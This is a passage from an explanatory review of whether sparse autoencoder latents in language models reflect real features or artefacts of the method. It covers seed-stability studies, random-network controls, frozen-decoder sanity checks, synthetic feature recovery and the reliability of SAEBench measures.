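The only large causal test of labels here covered neurons rather than latents, and the labels did badly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues took prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced selected neurons' activations with those from the same prompt about another year. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer to match the other prompt no more often than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring when each one fired did much better, so suitable neurons existed and the labels had led to the wrong ones. The latents that passed causal tests were a few hand-picked examples, so they don't show what share of labels would pass a test like this one.

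The claim that many latents respond to recognisable patterns has held up, though later work has refined what their labels cover. Tests have overturned the conjecture that larger autoencoders would find a single set of basic units, at least at the sizes tried so far. Researchers have not yet resolved whether most labels describe what the latents do inside the model.

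## Whether sparse autoencoder features are more than artefacts of the method

A label can correctly describe when a latent fires without explaining anything about how the model works. The early papers on sparse autoencoders encouraged the stronger claim that latents correspond to the variables the model computes with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) quote Anthropic researchers who hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and to use such a list to check, for instance, that "a model will never lie". Both hopes depend on that claim, and both assume that there is one correct way to split a network's activations into features and that an autoencoder finds it.

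A latent is an artefact if it comes from something other than what the model has learned, such as the autoencoder's random starting values or patterns in the text. With tens of thousands of latents, some will also match any given concept by chance. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities since early 2025.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The autoencoders saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired them with a standard matching algorithm to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a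 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between the two runs. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. EleutherAI's blog post about this work gives about 53 per cent. The share therefore depends on the set-up, but in every version a large part of the latents is missing from the second run.

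Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something unrelated. On average, latents that recurred in more runs had better label scores, but many that appeared only once also scored well.

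One defence is that each run finds a different part of a larger set of real features, in which case more runs should find matches for the remaining latents. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, and about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Nine runs are too few to establish where the curve ends, but the result is not what one would expect if the autoencoders were sampling from a fairly small set of real features.

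The result depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller autoencoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those in the first papers, and found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older design is more stable than TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell with more latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later attempt to predict which latents will recur, and links stability to how crowded a latent's surroundings are.

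Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list the features the model "truly" uses. Even a latent that recurs in every autoencoder could be an artefact, because two autoencoders trained on the same text can both pick up a pattern that belongs to the text rather than the model.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control missing from Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, latents from a network that had learned nothing. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

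- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with a fresh random embedding for every occurrence of every token, so that even the identity of the words was lost.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those on which the latent had fired. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomised ones overlapped, while the version with meaningless embeddings scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar.

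In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher, but the difference shrank in larger ones. The small-model result agrees with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found a clear difference in label scores between a trained and a random one-layer transformer.

A random network can produce such latents because language is already sparse. Most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network still gives different words different activations. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that fires only on "Wednesday". Its label will be easy to write and nearly perfect, although the network has learned nothing about what the word means.

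Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the texts that activate it most strongly. A latent that fires only on "Wednesday" has H = 0, and one that fires equally on all seven days has H = log 7, or about 1.95. H rose from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. So the latents of trained and random networks differ, but the usual score doesn't capture the difference because it measures how accurate a label is, not whether the label describes anything interesting.

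The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It appeared at ICLR in 2026 under its present title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title points to a problem with the scores instead of the autoencoders, which fits the results better. According to a forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers had a similar response. They accepted the results but thought the labelling procedure explained part of them.

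### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for testing interpretability findings against controls. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the pictures. The scanner had measured so many places that some were bound to match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

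The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with entirely random weights. Using 300 film reviews, it found activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe trained on these activations did better than chance. It recommends checking every finding by running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

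The analogy between the dead salmon and autoencoders is imperfect, because a dead fish perceives nothing, whereas a random transformer still receives words and passes on information about them. Heap and colleagues allow that an autoencoder might be describing this simple process correctly. A "Wednesday" latent in a random network isn't a false discovery like the salmon's emotions. But it would be a mistake to take an equally good label in a trained network as a sign of something the network had learned.

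*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls this kind of control "a low bar". A method can pass it and still give one of several incompatible explanations that fit the network equally well, as happened with the different seeds. The paper therefore suggests narrower controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

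A different control leaves the language model alone and cripples the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting either the encoder or the decoder:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay random, and the autoencoder learns only when to use each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
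- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what excites each latent, and the autoencoder learns only the firing threshold and the directions.

If autoencoders discover real features, the fully trained version should easily outperform versions that are not fully trained. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The evaluation covered reconstruction and three abilities that other researchers had taken as signs of real features.

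The label test used 200 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model used the label to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can stand for a known concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The researchers picked the latent whose activity differed most between texts with and without the concept, then used it to classify new texts.

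Causal editing tests whether latents can be used to change one fact without changing others. For the fact that Paris is in France, the researchers used a training procedure to choose some of the latents for "Paris" and replaced them with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model says that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

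According to the abstract, the baselines matched trained autoencoders on labels (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), though these figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives detailed results for BatchTopK, a common design, with an average of 160 latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

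| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing came from the frozen decoder. The 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which also had the best label score, given as 0.88 in the main text. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure.

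On the causal editing test, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve everything it should but fail to change the target. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is therefore little better than no edit, while the trained autoencoder's 0.720 is a real effect. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but mainly because hardly any edits worked.

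Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the differences were statistically significant, using three random seeds and 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. They write that about a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons showed no significant gap, but by these counts it is nearly a third. With only three seeds, a test can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant gap doesn't show that the two are equal.

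### How random the baselines are

The best-performing baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues introduced it after noticing that an autoencoder reached most of its final quality within the first 5 per cent of training, while its directions were still close to where they had started. They calculated that the chance of any random direction starting within 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They concluded that the soft-frozen autoencoder could hardly line up with meaningful features, and must instead have combined nearly random directions efficiently.

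That calculation leaves out how much a direction can learn inside the limit. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form

direction = 0.8r + 0.6f

where f is a real feature at right angles to r. Its similarity to f is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the "nearly random" direction can be some 30 times closer to a real feature than chance would make it. The researchers did try tighter limits. At 0.95, probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, but even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 to a feature. The baseline shows that autoencoders do well without moving their directions far, which is interesting, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing.

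The encoder matters most for the labels, since a label describes when a latent fires. Both versions of the frozen decoder leave the encoder free to learn this. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 per cent of latents had label scores above 0.7, far short of the trained version. The examples they picked from the best of these were still coherent, including one for words that express kindness, so some random latents are easy to label.

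The results for sparse probing are harder to dismiss. With a single latent, a frozen encoder reached 0.638, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing and not far below the trained autoencoder's 0.721. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. Much of the frozen encoder's score comes from selecting the best of 73,728 latents. When the probe could use five latents, the trained autoencoder scored 0.849, against 0.797 for the best baseline.

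Later work has begun to use these baselines. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trained autoencoders with random decoders on an image model, among others. In every setting, the fully trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations better with fewer features active at a time. This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' figures for explained variance. It means that training finds directions that suit the activations, but not necessarily that the model computes with those directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a frozen decoder as a routine baseline, as Korznikov and colleagues hoped others would.

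### Recovering features that are known in advance

All these tests are indirect, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial activations from features they choose themselves, as Sharkey's team at Conjecture did in 2022. Korznikov and colleagues made the task harder by using 3,200 random feature directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. They built each activation by adding about 20 of these directions together. Their autoencoder had 3,200 latents, enough to represent every feature. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a similarity above 0.8 to that of at least one latent.

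An autoencoder can rebuild activations quite well from mostly wrong features. When all features were equally common, two standard designs explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. One recovered 225 features (7 per cent) and the other 297 (9 per cent), almost all of them among the most common.

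The trouble came partly from how crowded the space was. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical similarity of 0.1, so 20 active features disturb the reading of any other feature by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, compared with a reading of about 1 for a feature that is present. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 160 random features would disturb it by only about 0.26. The invented features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones.

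The task wasn't impossible, though. The later version of the paper tested four designs. Three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and the fourth, TopK, recovered more. TopK also did best on a more realistic set of invented features with built-in correlations. When each design could use about 20 latents at a time, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

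This advantage disappeared on Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as frozen versions of the other designs did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was peculiar to the artificial data. TopK may instead find more real features in Gemma that the benchmarks fail to detect. Paulo and Belrose's results count against that, because TopK's latents changed the most from seed to seed, and autoencoders that all found the true features would agree with one another.

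Matching directions also isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has recovered a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can learn the right direction while the latent almost never fires for that feature, because other latents outcompete it. Interventions can detect this failure, which similarity scores miss.

Board games let researchers test autoencoders on trained networks with known features. Karvonen and colleagues did this in 2024 with models trained on chess and Othello. According to Heap and colleagues, the autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. Heap and colleagues found the opposite for language.

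They suggest that the data explain the difference, since a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare in the way that most words are. How the researchers measured success probably matters too. A network has to learn to work out the board position from the moves, and Li and colleagues' probes could hardly recover the discs from an untrained Othello network. Recovering the board is therefore a test of what the network has learned, whereas any recognisable pattern can earn a good label score. The chess result is encouraging for autoencoders, but it covers small models of a game in which researchers already knew what to look for.

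### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

If latents were the model's own variables, they should help detect and change what the model does. In 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, studied sparse probing on a large collection of classification tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites their work as a reason to doubt the quality of autoencoders compared with supervised methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published its own negative results in March 2025 and announced in the title that it was giving autoencoder research a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott's example about harmful prompts came from the DeepMind team's work.

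A third comparison, AxBench, reported that simple baselines also beat autoencoders at steering a model's output in a chosen direction. A reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, cited in Stanford's annotated rap lyrics *Methodological disaster zone*, disputes that result.

Autoencoders seem to have done better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two 2025 papers on this, one about using autoencoders to generate hypotheses and one titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. This division makes sense because somebody with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a probe for exactly that distinction, while an autoencoder has to divide its capacity among thousands of patterns. Without labelled examples, a probe can't be trained,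 and a list of candidate patterns is valuable even if many are useless.

Neither outcome is strong evidence about whether latents are real. An autoencoder could represent a true feature slightly inaccurately and so perform worse than a probe fitted to the task. It could also suggest a good hypothesis about a collection of texts by detecting a pattern in them, whether or not the model uses that pattern. The worse performance weakens the practical case for autoencoders and removes a success that supporters might have used as evidence.

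### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most of these comparisons use SAEBench, a common set of tests. Chanin, who also led the study of absorption, examined whether six of its measures can tell good autoencoders from bad ones.

He began by running each test five times on the same autoencoder, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random choices within the test. Any variation was therefore noise. From it he calculated how far apart two single scores have to be before the difference means anything:

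| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset version of sparse probing is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' collection. Korznikov and colleagues used the smaller version, on the same layer of the same model, and their best baseline scored 0.029 lower than the trained autoencoder. That gap is below the smallest difference Chanin considers reliable for single runs. Averaging over three seeds makes their comparison somewhat more precise, but the test was poorly suited to deciding whether a small gap was real. Repeating the comparison on the larger version would be a natural next step.

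Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to one concept and checks that probes for other concepts still work. A related measure, spurious correlation removal, uses latents to remove a misleading clue, such as gender, from a probe for something else, such as profession. Chanin tracked four autoencoders through training and found that, when the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell over time. Taken at face value, this would mean an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He advises against using either measure.

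He then compared four autoencoders that differed in one setting, training each from three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different autoencoder scored best with each seed. Rankings of very different autoencoders were broadly similar from one score to another, with an average correlation of 0.44, but for similar autoencoders the correlation was only 0.08.

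A score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also checked some of the measures on artificial data with known features. Spurious correlation removal tended to give worse scores to better autoencoders when it removed many latents. Sparse probing on the larger collection was the most reliable measure overall. Label scores and causal editing couldn't be checked this way because they need real text and a real language model, so nobody yet knows how closely either one reflects the true features. They are two of the three abilities on which Korznikov and colleagues' baselines did well.

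### Unreal features or weak measures

These results could mean that the features aren't real, or only that the usual measures can't show whether they are. Korznikov and colleagues moved from the first interpretation towards the second. In the original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they concluded that autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, they conclude instead that current measures are "insufficient to certify" that autoencoders have learned meaningful features, and they add in the full text that the findings are not a verdict against the method. Heap and colleagues made a similar shift when they changed their paper's title.

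The evidence supports the later wording. Label scores can be high in untrained networks, probing scores stay well above chance when the encoder is random, and some benchmark scores get worse as autoencoders improve. These results concern the measures used to evaluate features. On tests that were sensitive to learning, trained models and trained autoencoders usually did better than their untrained counterparts, including on the spread of latents over tokens, on reconstruction and in chess.

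The experiments with invented features come closest to showing that latents are artefacts, since most of the latents in them matched none of the true features. They prove that this can happen even when the autoencoder reconstructs its input well, but not that it happens in a language model. The seed tests show that the set of latents an autoencoder learns is partly arbitrary. Such a set can still capture real structure, and some of the latents that appear in only one run may describe something the model uses.

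Better reconstruction shows that latents fit the activations, and more abstract latents show that the model has learned something, but neither shows that the model computes with those latents. To show that, researchers would have to choose latents by their labels, intervene on them, get larger and more specific effects than they get from equally well-labelled latents in a frozen autoencoder, and repeat this across seeds.

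Later tests have shown that high label scores are not enough to establish what a model has learned. It remains unresolved whether latents are the variables the model computes with.
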